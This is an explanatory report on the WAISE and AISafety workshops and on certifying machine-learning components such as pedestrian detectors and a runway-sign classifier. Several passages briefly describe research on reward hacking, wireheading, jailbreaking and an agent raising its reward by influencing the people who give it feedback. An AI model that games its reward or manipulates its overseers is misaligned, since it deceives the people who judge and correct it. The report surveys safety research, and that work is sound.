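# The WAISE and AISafety workshops: safety engineers and machine-learning researchers on certifying learned components

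## The two workshops and how their agenda changed, 2018 to 2026

WAISE and AISafety are two series of academic workshops on making systems that contain machine learning safe enough to use. WAISE, the International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, has met every year since 2018 alongside SafeComp, a conference of safety engineers. AISafety, the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety, began in 2019 alongside IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, where most attendees do AI research. Several people organised both workshops. They wanted to bring together safety engineers, who have spent decades approving brakes, autopilots and railway signals, and AI researchers, who build systems that nobody yet knows how to approve in the same way.

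Much of the discussion at both workshops concerns learned components. A learned component is a part of a system, such as a car's pedestrian detector, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. An assessor can read ordinary software line by line against its specification. A pedestrian detector offers no such lines to read, which makes trouble for certification: the formal acceptance, by an authority or assessor, that a system meets the safety rules that apply to it. For software in civil aircraft the guidance is DO-178C, and for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles the standard is ISO 26262. Both tie the amount of work to an integrity level, a grade of required rigour that rises with the harm a failure could cause. A fault that could disable the brakes demands far more testing and review than one that dims a reading lamp. (Cars have ASILs, aircraft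 have DALs and general industry has SILs; the idea is the same.)

A safety engineer identifies how a system could cause harm and must show that the risk is acceptable. The result is often an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Founders, publishers and format

The European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems established SafeComp in 1979, according to SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018), and the conference held its 37th edition in Västerås, Sweden, in 2018. The main conference accepted 20 of 63 papers that year, while its workshops accepted 49 of 73. Erwin Schoitsch, who chaired the workshops, explained that the organisers had encouraged authors to submit work in progress and "potentially controversial topics". WAISE papers are therefore likely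 to include first proposals as well as finished results.

WAISE was one of two new workshops in Västerås, on 18 September 2018. Its chairs were Huascar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST, Orlando Avila-García of the IT company Atos, Rob Alexander of the University of York and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath. Alexander (2018) had announced it that March in *Call for Papers*, sent to a system-safety mailing list, which suggests that the organisers hoped to reach system-safety specialists first. At least three reviewers read each WAISE paper before Springer publishes it with those of the other SafeComp workshops.

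Eleven months later Espinoza was in Macao for the first AISafety. He is the first-named editor of its proceedings from 2019 to 2021 and one of the editors afterwards, according to *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*, a page in dblp, the main computer-science bibliography. Theodorou joined the editors in 2023. Avila-García and Alexander sat on the 2024 programme committee, so by then all four founders of WAISE had worked on AISafety. Unlike WAISE, AISafety publishes its papers in CEUR-WS, a free online series for workshop proceedings.

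The same circle also ran a sister workshop, SafeAI, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Espinoza edited the 2019 volume, *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and three others (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019). Authors presented 22 papers there, according to *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that studies threats to human survival. CSER co-organised SafeAI and sponsored the first AISafety (CSER, 2019). The editors of the first AISafety volume included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the same threats, and people from Thales and CEA. People who worried about catastrophe from very capable AI therefore shared the organising with people from industrial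 and government laboratories from the beginning.

At both workshops, authors give short talks and then discuss their papers with a critic. Each of the six sessions at WAISE 2018 ended in a debate panel with one or two "paper discussants" named in the programme. The first session fitted three papers and the debate into an hour. Rob Ashmore, one of its discussants, was also an author of one of its papers, and Espinoza was himself a discussant in the third session. In the 2019 call for AISafety, the organisers also promised short pitches and a common panel, with a second day for a wider discussion of the "AI Safety Landscape". By 2024 AISafety had set rules for these roles. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes ten-minute talks, a discussant who critically reviews the session's papers, and a debate among the presenters,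 the discussant and the audience.

### What the first call asked for

The call for WAISE (2018) listed 29 topics, an odd mixture for either profession. Safety engineers would have recognised safety standards and certification, continuous verification, and runtime monitoring, which means checking a component while it operates so that the system can fall back to a safe action. Other topics came from researchers who think about advanced AI, including reward hacking, scalable oversight and value alignment. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well on its reward signal without doing what its designers meant. Scalable oversight means supervising a system whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check piece by piece, and value alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. The list also included weaponization and the trolley problem.

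The steering committee was just as mixed. Stuart Russell of Berkeley had become one of the best-known advocates of research on controlling advanced AI, while Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville doubts that such control is possible. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon works on the safety of self-driving cars, and he gave the opening keynote on the technical and social issues of autonomous vehicles.

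The submitted papers covered a narrower range of topics than the list. None of the 17 papers had reward hacking or scalable oversight in its title. The largest session, with four papers, was "Uncertainty in Automated Driving", and a second session on automated driving closed the day. Between those two sessions, a group mostly from Brazil presented its paper on the different mindsets of AI researchers and system safety engineers in a session called "Challenges in AI Safety".

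But the programme did mix different fields. The talks after lunch covered safety engineering for unmanned aircraft, then whether to issue driving licences to autonomous vehicles. Within two hours they had moved on to the neuropsychology of human values and a proposal by Vahid Behzadan, Arslan Munir and Yampolskiy to treat failures of AI by analogy with mental disorders. The other sessions covered machine-learning reliability and the ethical design of autonomous systems, including autonomous weapons.

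The call for WAISE (2019), held in Turku, Finland, opened with the same statement of scope. By then, authors working on the topics missing from the 2018 programme could submit to another workshop, AISafety, which first met a month before the Turku meeting. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019) lists a session called "Reinforcement Learning Safety", about systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues presented a method for penalising side effects, the changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli had a paper on the closely related idea of conservative agency, and a poster covered wireheading, in which an agent interferes with its own reward. The other sessions were "Safe Learning", "Safe Autonomous Vehicles" and "AI Value Alignment, Ethics and Bias".

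In 2019 the two workshops had similar stated agendas but rather different programmes. Each drew much of its programme from the conference it was held alongside.

### Counting the papers by theme

A rough count of paper titles by theme shows the later drift in the agenda. It covers six editions: WAISE in 2018 and 2025, and AISafety in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2024. Each paper in the main programme is assigned to one theme by its title alone, and the count excludes invited talks and posters.

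A title that mentions a language model, generative AI or AI-generated text is counted under language models, whatever else it mentions. A title that mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) is counted under general AI. "Perception and uncertainty" covers what a model recognises, how far to trust its output, and how it performs on unfamiliar, noisy or hostile data. "Assurance and standards" covers work on judging, analysing or arguing whether a system is safe enough, and on the rules it must meet. Ethics includes accountability and bias. The rest is "other", at least half of which is reinforcement learning.

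| Edition | Papers | Perception and uncertainty | Assurance and standards | Ethics and value alignment | General AI | Language models | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAISE 2018 | 17 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AISafety 2019 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| AISafety 2021 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AISafety 2023 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AISafety 2024 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
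| WAISE 2025 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Some of these placements are arguable. For example, the mindsets paper counts as assurance, and a 2025 paper on missing data in a diabetes predictor counts as ethics because its title includes "ethical implications". With eight or nine papers in an edition, reclassifying one noticeably changes the balance of topics, so differences of one or two papers mean little.

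Ethics, value alignment and general AI account for 11 of the 30 papers in the first two rows and 2 of the 37 in the other four, a fall too large to be explained by how the papers were sorted. Language models rose from none of the first 50 papers to 5 of the last 17. Perception and uncertainty is the largest theme overall, with 25 of the 67 papers. Assurance and standards, which an outsider might expect "safety engineering" to mean, has 13.

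AISafety's agenda changed early. According to dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2021* (2021), that year's programme had two sessions on robustness, perception and attacks, and a new one on the qualification and certification of AI-based systems. This gave safety engineering its own session at the AI researchers' conference. The new session's three papers covered a safety case for hardware faults in neural networks, aviation standards, and assurance cases for AI components. Michael Kläs, first author of the assurance-case paper, had presented a classification of uncertainty at WAISE in 2018.

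General AI was still on the agenda in 2021, however. Three of the seven posters were about it or close to it: one by Yampolskiy on the uncontrollability of AI, another by Yampolskiy on how human and machine intelligence differ, and a third, by Yampolskiy and three others, that used chess to test the idea of an AI confined to giving advice. Ethics returned in 2022, when the programme opened with a session on fairness, bias and accountability (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022, contents page of *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (AISafety 2022)*). These topics are closer to what a regulator might ask about than the moral machines of 2018 were. The same programme had a session on "AI Robustness, Generative Models and Adversarial Learning", months before ChatGPT made generative models widely known.

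The gap between the two WAISE rows is seven years, so the table cannot date the change there.

### Merger, language models and a shrinking AISafety

In 2023 AISafety ran jointly with a separate IJCAI workshop on safe reinforcement learning. The two committees had agreed that together they could offer "a more compelling programme", according to Safe RL's *AI Safety* (2023). The workshops shared a timetable, but each kept its own committee and chose its own papers. The joint proceedings in dblp's *AISafety/SafeRL@IJCAI 2023* (2023) hold nine papers in five sessions. More papers may have been presented, because Safe RL authors could choose whether to publish in that volume.

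One 2023 session, titled "AI Governance and Policy/Value Alignment", contained a single paper, "An open source perspective on AI and alignment with the EU AI Act". "Alignment" in this paper's title referred to a European law, whereas the 2019 papers on alignment had been about human values.

Generative AI entered the scope statement for AISafety (2024), where the organisers warned that it and large language models could compromise human values "with harmful or untruthful responses". They added a question on how to safeguard such systems and a topic on complying with recent AI regulation. Reward hacking, side effects and scalable oversight stayed on the list, some in the exact words of the 2018 WAISE call. The list also included the safety of AGI and corrigibility, which is a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off.

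The programme was quite different from the call. Pedroza and colleagues report that the committee received 11 submissions and accepted 8. None of the eight titles mentions AGI, corrigibility or reward hacking, or even reinforcement learning, which the preface announces as a particular focus that year. AISafety's organisers seem to have still wanted papers on a long-term agenda after authors had stopped submitting them.

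Two of the eight papers were about language. One was on detecting text unlike a model's training data, and the other was on how prompts affect the detection of AI-written text. The rest were mostly about robustness and reliability, with one on privacy. The keynotes leaned towards industry. Konstantin Dmitriev spoke on certifying machine learning in aviation, and Loïc Cantat on the findings of the French research programme Confiance.ai.

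AISafety shrank from 13 papers and 7 posters in 2019 to 8 papers in 2024, while public concern about AI grew enormously. This was probably because researchers with results on language-model safety could, by 2024, submit them to the largest machine-learning conferences, which had more to offer than a small workshop. The submission figures alone cannot confirm this guess.

The latest AISafety edition found for this report was held in Jeju in August 2024, but the series may not have ended. The 2026 IJCAI conference had a workshop on Safe Physical AI, about robots and other embodied systems (IJCAI, 2026). Its topics included runtime verification and the gap between classical robot safety and statistical learning. The workshop overlaps a good deal with AISafety, but it has a new name and is presented as a first edition.

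### WAISE and SafeComp in 2025 and 2026

WAISE continued, and its eighth edition, in Stockholm in September 2025, had nine papers, listed in Törngren, Gallina and colleagues (2025), *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops*. Three were on generative AI. Only one of these is about making a language model safe, by protecting it against jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The other two use generative AI as a tool for the safety engineer, one to help with fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace an accident back to combinations of failures, and the other to find unsafe interactions between functions in a vehicle. "AI applied to safety engineering" was already on the 2018 list, among the less conspicuous entries.

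SafeComp and its workshops still drew a practical audience in 2025, with about half of the 198 attendees coming from industry, according to SAFECOMP's *The 44th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security* (2025). The closing panel discussed AI under the law, and two of its four panellists, Ibrahim Habli and Rafia Inam, had been authors at the first WAISE.

By September 2026, when SafeComp met in Valencia, WAISE was no longer the obvious place there for a paper on AI. WAISE, in its ninth edition, was one of eight workshops, and SafeComp (2026) lists two new ones on AI: ORCAS, on overreliance on AI systems in safety-critical work, and DAIES, on dependable AI in embedded systems.

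The main conference had changed more. SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program* (2026) lists a session on the "Safety of AI-Based Systems", another on industrial safety engineering "in the AI-Era", and a keynote on the safety of physical AI by Gianpiero Negri of Amazon Robotics. Of the 23 papers in its regular sessions, 10 mention AI, machine learning or a particular form of either in the title, compared with 2 of 20 in 2018. Simon Burton co-wrote one of those two 2018 papers, on validating a machine-learning function for automated driving, and chaired the session on AI-based systems in Valencia.

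That shift probably accounts for part of WAISE's smaller programme in 2025. The main conference in 2026 included a paper on whether tests cover all the operating conditions an AI system was designed for, a topic that would have suited WAISE in 2018. Kläs also had a position paper in Valencia's programme, on the practical difficulty of measuring uncertainty in general-purpose AI on generative tasks.

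## Different instincts: the 2018 debate on AI and system safety mindsets

In *Concerns on the Differences Between AI and System Safety Mindsets Impacting Autonomous Vehicles Safety*, a paper at the first WAISE, Alexandre Nascimento of the University of São Paulo and colleagues discussed why safety engineers and AI researchers might find it difficult to work together. They later described the paper as a preliminary study and followed it with a literature review that quantifies the disagreement.

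In *A Systematic Literature Review About the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues describe a disagreement about the safety of AI in vehicles. Many AI researchers and vehicle manufacturers expect AI to make driving safer, because automation should prevent a large share of accidents. Other researchers, mainly in system safety, argue that AI could make vehicles more dangerous.

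### What the review counted

For an April 2019 preprint, Nascimento and colleagues searched seven databases for papers on safety, AI and autonomous vehicles, with no limit on date, and retrieved 4,870 records. Of these, 3,999 came from SpringerLink, which did not let them restrict the search to titles, abstracts and keywords. Once they applied that restriction themselves, 230 records remained. Removing duplicates left 97, dropping book chapters, editorials and similar items left 86, and a check for relevance left 59.

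Of those 59 papers, 48 present AI as lowering safety risk and 11 present it as raising the risk. Most of the 48 are about making the vehicle perform a task; 22 deal with sensors and perception, such as detecting pedestrians or speed bumps, and 11 with navigation and control. Of the 11 that present AI as raising risk, five are about forecasting faults (including testing and verification), four about ethics and policy, and two about dependability and trust. The review concludes that research on AI in vehicles needs "a serious safety agenda".

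This is a fair description of 59 papers but weak evidence about mindsets. The study coded papers rather than people, and none of its six coding categories recorded a writer's profession. Someone who has built a better pedestrian detector will naturally present it as good for safety, and the same person could dwell on danger when writing about the limits of testing.

Six of the ten authors belonged to a safety analysis group and the other four worked for Ericsson, which funded the study. They agreed on the codes among themselves, and some of the decisions were close. A paper on remote-controlled vehicles moved from navigation to human factors between the preprint and the journal version, though the split of 48 to 11 did not change.

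The search also excluded machine-learning papers that don't mention safety, and papers that mention "deep learning" or "neural networks" but none of the three broader search terms. The sample ends in April 2018, five months before the first WAISE, so it contains nothing from either workshop.

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, 68% of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The survey defined AI safety broadly, including robustness and trustworthiness, so it was easy to agree. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that most of these researchers do not care about safety.

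People in machine learning may not know safety engineers' methods. In a study reported in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), researchers showed two standard techniques for finding hazards to machine-learning practitioners with no expertise in safety or reliability engineering, and asked how useful the techniques would be. The study was small and mostly involved people at large companies, but its findings fit a gap in training better than a gap in values.

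### A pedestrian detector with 99% accuracy

Suppose a pedestrian detector gives the right answer on 99% of its test images. A machine-learning researcher will probably ask how to raise the score, perhaps with more data or a larger model. This is sensible, since a detector that misses fewer people is usually better. A safety engineer will want to know more about the 1% of images it got wrong.

It matters which images the detector gets wrong. If only one test image in a hundred contains a pedestrian, a detector that never reports a pedestrian is 99% accurate. Even on a better test, most of the errors might involve wheelchair users or people walking at dusk.

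A car's camera takes many images, so a single miss rarely matters, but repeated misses with a shared cause can. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of images and each miss is independent, the chance of missing the same person ten times in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. But if it misses the person because of a dark coat at night, it will probably miss all ten times, and the chance is close to 1 in 100. The detector's test score is the same in both cases. Adding a second detector may not help if it has learned from the same data. In 2024, safety and machine-learning specialists at a seminar were still calling for research on how to identify such common causes, as Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (2024).

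If a detector misses a pedestrian, the vehicle might still brake because another sensor has registered an obstacle, or it might be moving slowly enough for the pedestrian to step aside. These factors are outside the detector, which is why Troubitsyna and colleagues call a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction in terms. They propose measuring the performance of the component and the safety of the whole system, but admit that nobody has a systematic way to get from one to the other. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common score for classifiers, argues that many approaches to responsible AI confuse safety with better functionality, although accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

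People who work on safety disagree about how to decide whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) distinguishes a "binary" view, which requires a definite boundary within which the system is safe, from a "probabilistic" one, which relies on measured probabilities. The paper favours the probabilistic view for systems with learned components, on the grounds that probably no one can draw the boundary precisely.

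The contrast between the professions is also unfair to some machine-learning researchers. Two years before WAISE, Varshney argued in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) that minimising average error, the founding principle of modern machine learning, is not enough in applications where safety matters. One of the four strategies Varshney borrowed from engineering was safe failure, which in machine learning could mean bringing in a person for difficult or rare examples.

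### Reward and cost inside an assurance case

John Bragg of the missile manufacturer MBDA and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York brought the two instincts together in a WAISE paper, *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (2018). They outlined an assurance case for a reinforcement-learning system, which receives rewards for good decisions and penalties for bad ones. They had in mind a system that keeps learning in use, so the way it makes decisions may change from day to day.

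Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, for given stakeholders in a given environment. Four further claims support it:

- The system's present configuration is safe.
- When the system changes its behaviour in response to a reward or cost, the change introduces no new hazard.
- If no safe change is possible, the system can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- In the fail-safe state, the system still provides minimum safety with reduced functions.

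A machine-learning researcher would normally tune the reward and cost until the system performs well. Bragg and Habli make them part of the safety argument, so the designer has to justify them to an assessor. If they are too protective, reinforcement learning offers little benefit. For example, a car penalised heavily for coming near a pedestrian might never pull out from a busy kerb. Settings that are too liberal could increase the risk significantly.

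Bragg and Habli apply the same reasoning to learning. Engineers who forbid every mistake may prevent the system from learning what is safest and limit it to their own idea of safety, which may be too pessimistic. One solution is to let it make mistakes in simulation, although a simulation always differs somewhat from the real environment. They also point out that wrong decisions are not always unsafe, and a test score does not show which ones are.

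However, Bragg and Habli weaken their argument by using "reward" and "cost" both for the signals that the system learns from and for real benefits and harms. In one example the reward is a larger safety margin and the cost is a loss of privacy. But the signal is only a proxy for the benefit, which leaves room for reward hacking, so an assessor would need evidence that a system with a high reward is behaving safely. Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for their claims to later work and close with open questions, including how far a system should be allowed to write its own safety case.

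### General AI in the same rooms

Some people at the workshops fitted neither description. Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked in York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, explained why in *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020). Ward wrote that, apart from AI researchers in general, two separate communities work on "AI safety". One consists of assurance engineers, who set requirements for a real system and collect evidence that it meets them. The other studies AI that could become more capable than people, and how to give it the right goals.

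*A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy, 2018), from the first WAISE, belongs to the second of these traditions. It starts from much the same premise as Bragg and Habli, that these systems are becoming too complex for anyone to establish in advance how they will behave, and proposes treating their failures as mental disorders. For example, an agent that interferes with its own reward resembles an addict, and one that has received extremely negative rewards might develop something like post-traumatic stress disorder.

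Behzadan and colleagues want to compile a catalogue of such disorders, modelled on the manual American psychiatrists use. Developers would detect a disorder partly by looking for statistical deviations in behaviour. They could then retrain the agent in a controlled environment, as in behavioural therapy, or manipulate its reward signals from outside, as a drug acts on dopamine. Behzadan and colleagues prefer treatment when switching off or resetting the agent is not feasible or would destroy useful things it has learned, whereas Bragg and Habli would have put the agent into a fail-safe state.

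Part of the proposal is runtime monitoring under another name. It is a research agenda without an experiment, and a safety engineer would struggle to use it because it does not start from a particular use or from the people the system could hurt. Looking for deviations can also miss the most dangerous faults. If a detector always overlooks people in dark coats, the failure is part of its normal behavior and would not show up as a deviation.

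At the first AISafety workshop a year later, a group from DeepMind presented *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019), which took a more exact approach to general AI by drawing the leading proposals for safe AGI in a common notation. A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows show what affects what, with separate symbols for the agent's decisions and for the quantities it tries to maximise. The proposals include reward modelling, in which a system learns its reward from human feedback. If a path of arrows runs from the agent's decisions through that feedback to its reward, a designer can see before building anything that the agent may be able to increase its reward by influencing the people who give the feedback.

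That would have been useful to Bragg and Habli, whose argument has no step for checking whether the system could earn its reward in an unintended way. It would be of little use for the pedestrian detector, which does not choose actions to improve its score. Everitt and colleagues were comparing general designs for future agents, whereas an assessor has to judge one product on particular roads.

### The divide in 2025

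Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, is a longtime machine-learning researcher, but much of his 2025 talk, *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, could have come from a safety engineer. He compared the two professions' methods. Safety engineers define the operating conditions, divide them into scenarios, and assess the hazards and risks in each. They then choose an acceptable risk and design the system to achieve it. Dietterich's example is a risk of death of 1 in 10⁸ hours for a lorry on a motorway. Machine-learning developers, by contrast, collect data from as many sources as possible, often data gathered for another purpose.

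Dietterich objects that the usual method does not guarantee that the data cover the operating conditions well, or that the model will meet the safety requirements. The existing statistical guarantees fail under distribution shift, when the data encountered in use differ from the training data. A score of 99% per image cannot be compared with a risk per hour until the safety engineer's questions are answered.

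He did not say that learned components can never meet such requirements, and he proposed two changes that would help. Developers should deliberately collect training data for every scenario. They should also check how the model behaves between its training examples. For two neighbouring examples x₁ and x₂, and a number α between 0 and 1, they would look for the largest difference between

f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) and αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂),

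where f is the learned function. If the difference is always small, the function runs almost straight from one known point to the next and does nothing wild in between. Dietterich warned that the methods for computing this may not scale to large models. For a pedestrian detector there is a further difficulty: a blend of two street photographs is not a street scene, and a function can be smooth and still wrong.

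Another of Dietterich's examples involves no detection error. A car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and its records show that it did, but only because a pedestrian saw it coming and jumped out of the way. He wants systems to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved, and to count the event as a near miss.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers from the Technical University of Braunschweig and several companies, including Mercedes-Benz, argues from the safety side that research, standards and regulation separate "AI-related" from "non-AI-related" problems too sharply. Koopman, the keynote speaker at the first WAISE, has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the traditional development process in which each design step has a matching test. Nolte, Salem and colleagues reply that much of the damage to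 this process comes from the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation, however they build the system.

Their example also involves a pedestrian, who is about to step out from between two parked vehicles. The car cannot detect the pedestrian and is driving too fast to stop. Even a perfect detector would not have helped. The fault is in the specification, which omitted hidden areas that might contain a pedestrian, so a car with hand-written rules could have hit the same person. Correcting the specification also adds a requirement that the learned component's training data include labelled hidden areas.

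Nolte and colleagues accept that some problems are specific to AI. Engineers cannot inspect a model with billions of parameters as they would an ordinary design, a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal, and someone has to show that the training data are sufficient. The hidden pedestrian suits their argument particularly well. A pedestrian in plain view whom the detector misses because of a dark coat would have been a harder case, since the specification may be good and the fault lies in what the model has learned. They also leave out systems that go on learning in use, which they regard as an additional category of challenges. Bragg and Habli had sketched an assurance case for such systems in 2018.

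## Certifying a learned component before release

DO-178C and ISO 26262 both assume that engineers can write down what software should do and then show that the code does it. This works well for most software but fails at almost every step for a pedestrian detector, so contributors to the two workshops have tried different approaches. Some keep the existing standard and limit the learned component's role. Others build an argument from evidence of how well the component performs, or extend the system of integrity levels to cover AI.

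### What the standards require of ordinary software

Suppose a car has to brake for obstacles. Engineers analyse the hazards and write a high-level requirement, for example that the car shall brake when an obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance. They refine this into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, such as a formula for the stopping distance at each speed. A programmer then writes the code. Engineers must be able to trace every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to the code that implements it.

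Testers base their tests on the requirements and then measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If no test has run a line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line does something nobody asked for.

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) count 43 objectives for verification alone in DO-178C. How many apply depends on the program's level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the code brakes when an obstacle is close and the car is moving, one pair of tests must differ only in whether the obstacle is close, and another only in whether the car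 is moving.

ISO 26262 follows much the same path from hazards to tested code. Engineers set a function's ASIL by asking how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and whether the driver could still prevent the harm. The standard lists methods for each stage of development, with stronger recommendations at higher ASILs.

People often attach failure rates to these levels. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives roughly one failure in 10⁹ hours for DAL A, one in 10⁵ for DAL C and one in 10⁸ for ASIL D. These numbers are mostly nominal for software. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that engineers measure random failures in hardware but apply more rigorous techniques to software as the level rises. An assessor's confidence in software therefore comes from these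 techniques, so it is a serious problem that they do not fit neural networks.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Nobody can write a complete specification of "pedestrian", which would have to cover a child in a carnival costume, a person on crutches and someone half hidden by a pram. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, point out that machine learning is appealing because a model can infer the function from examples without a detailed specification. The training images then replace the missing requirements, but a reviewer cannot check them for completeness as they would a written document.

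Assessors also cannot trace each part of a network to the requirement it implements. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to match individual weights to particular functions. For example, no single weight is responsible for handling wheelchair users.

Code coverage is the oddest case because a network achieves it so easily. The network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, with hardly any branches in the code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input ran all of the code, so a photograph of an empty street could give a pedestrian detector 100% coverage.

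According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, partly because it may make behaviour harder to predict and test. ISO 26262 does not mention AI, so carmakers are free to use it, but they still have to produce the traces and the coverage.

### Limiting the role: a runway-sign classifier

Konstantin Dmitriev of the Technical University of Munich gave a keynote at AISafety 2024 whose title, as Pedroza and colleagues list it, includes "an End-to-End Certification Case Study". The case study was probably about the runway-sign classifier on which he had already published several papers.

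*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes three versions of a system that finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera on the front of an aircraft. The first shows the signs to pilots, who keep watching the taxiway and stay in control, so DAL D is enough. The second can warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without clearance, so it needs DAL C. The third, for fully autonomous taxiing, would need DAL B or A. The required level rises with the consequences of a mistake, although the signs are equally hard to read in all three versions.

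For DAL D, Dmitriev's team found a way to fit a network into DO-178C as it stands. They treat the trained model as a set of low-level requirements. Since the model consists of simple arithmetic, a programmer can write code from it. Nobody can trace or review such requirements, but DAL D doesn't require this, because the objectives for low-level requirements only begin at DAL C. The team also considered treating the weights as a configuration file, but dropped the idea because they would have had to verify all the behaviour that the file produces.

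On this reading, a developer can meet every Level D objective if the network stops learning before release. This is a fair use of the standard, but an assessor learns very little about the network from it. The approach is acceptable because Level D software can do little harm.

The awkward objectives apply at DAL C, so the team changed the architecture by adding a second network of a different design, which another person built in another programming language. One network learned from images made with the flight simulator FlightGear, the other from images made with X-Plane. Each network draws a box around the sign and names it. A safety monitor then divides the area where the boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and marks the output as invalid if this ratio is below 0.32 or if the networks name different signs. If one network misreads a holding-position sign and the other reads it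 correctly, the monitor therefore rejects the wrong answer. The team argues that with this protection each network needs only DAL D, although the whole system has DAL C.

They then went through 23 objectives that DAL C adds to DAL D and that machine learning affects:

| How the team dealt with the objective | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Met it directly | 14 | Reviewing the written requirements; testing the trained networks |
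| Tested the model in place of the final code | 4 | Showing that the code complies with the low-level requirements |
| Relied on the architecture | 5 | Tracing low-level requirements; running every statement in tests |

For four of the five items in the last row, the network breaks the chain. The fifth concerns how parts of the code depend on each other, and the team left it out of the study because ordinary methods can deal with it. Nobody has repaired the broken links, but the team argues that two different networks and a monitor make the gaps tolerable.

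The monitor works only if the networks make different mistakes, and there is little evidence that they do. All the images came from simulators and showed the same three American airports. In one set of 552 images, 48 showed snow. Both networks could miss a sign caked in snow in a way that neither simulator reproduces. Missing the sign is the worst failure for a system that guards a holding position, and if both networks miss it, they agree, so the monitor flags nothing.

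The threshold of 0.32 is also generous, since two boxes of equal size can be offset by half their width and still count as agreeing. The team chose it to keep the system available more than 95% of the time and did not base it on a study of shared errors.

Dmitriev and colleagues plan to study how dissimilar such networks really are, and how to detect images unlike the training data. The classifier's modest role is a better defence, because if it misses a sign, the crew is no worse off than without it, at least until they come to rely on it. The technology would be most useful for autonomous taxiing, which the team has left to future work, but this defence isn't available there.

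### Arguing from evidence: pedestrians with hidden legs

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, from Bosch and the University of York, started from the test results. At WAISE in 2019 they asked how much a performance measurement adds to an assurance case. Their claim about a pedestrian detector has the form

ρ(G(i, M(i))) > ContractPerformance, for every input i that satisfies the assumptions A.

Here M(i) is the model's output for the image i, and G is a guarantee, such as locating a pedestrian to within a certain number of pixels. The probability that the guarantee holds is ρ. One of the assumptions is that street furniture or prams may hide part of a person. Nobody can test every such image, so developers take a sample s, compute a measure E(s), and reason that

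E(s) > MeasurementTarget ⇒ ρ(G(i, M(i))) > ContractPerformance.

Everything depends on the arrow. A detector may find 99% of the pedestrians in its test images, but someone still has to explain why this says anything about the street. Burton and colleagues list what the explanation must establish:

- The sample can expose the faults that matter. If nobody in the test images stands behind a pram, the test cannot find a weakness with prams.
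- The sample represents the operating conditions. Test images often come from the same source as the training images and share their biases.
- The measurement tracks the performance that safety requires.
- The result extends to images outside the sample, including situations that nobody has yet recognised as dangerous.

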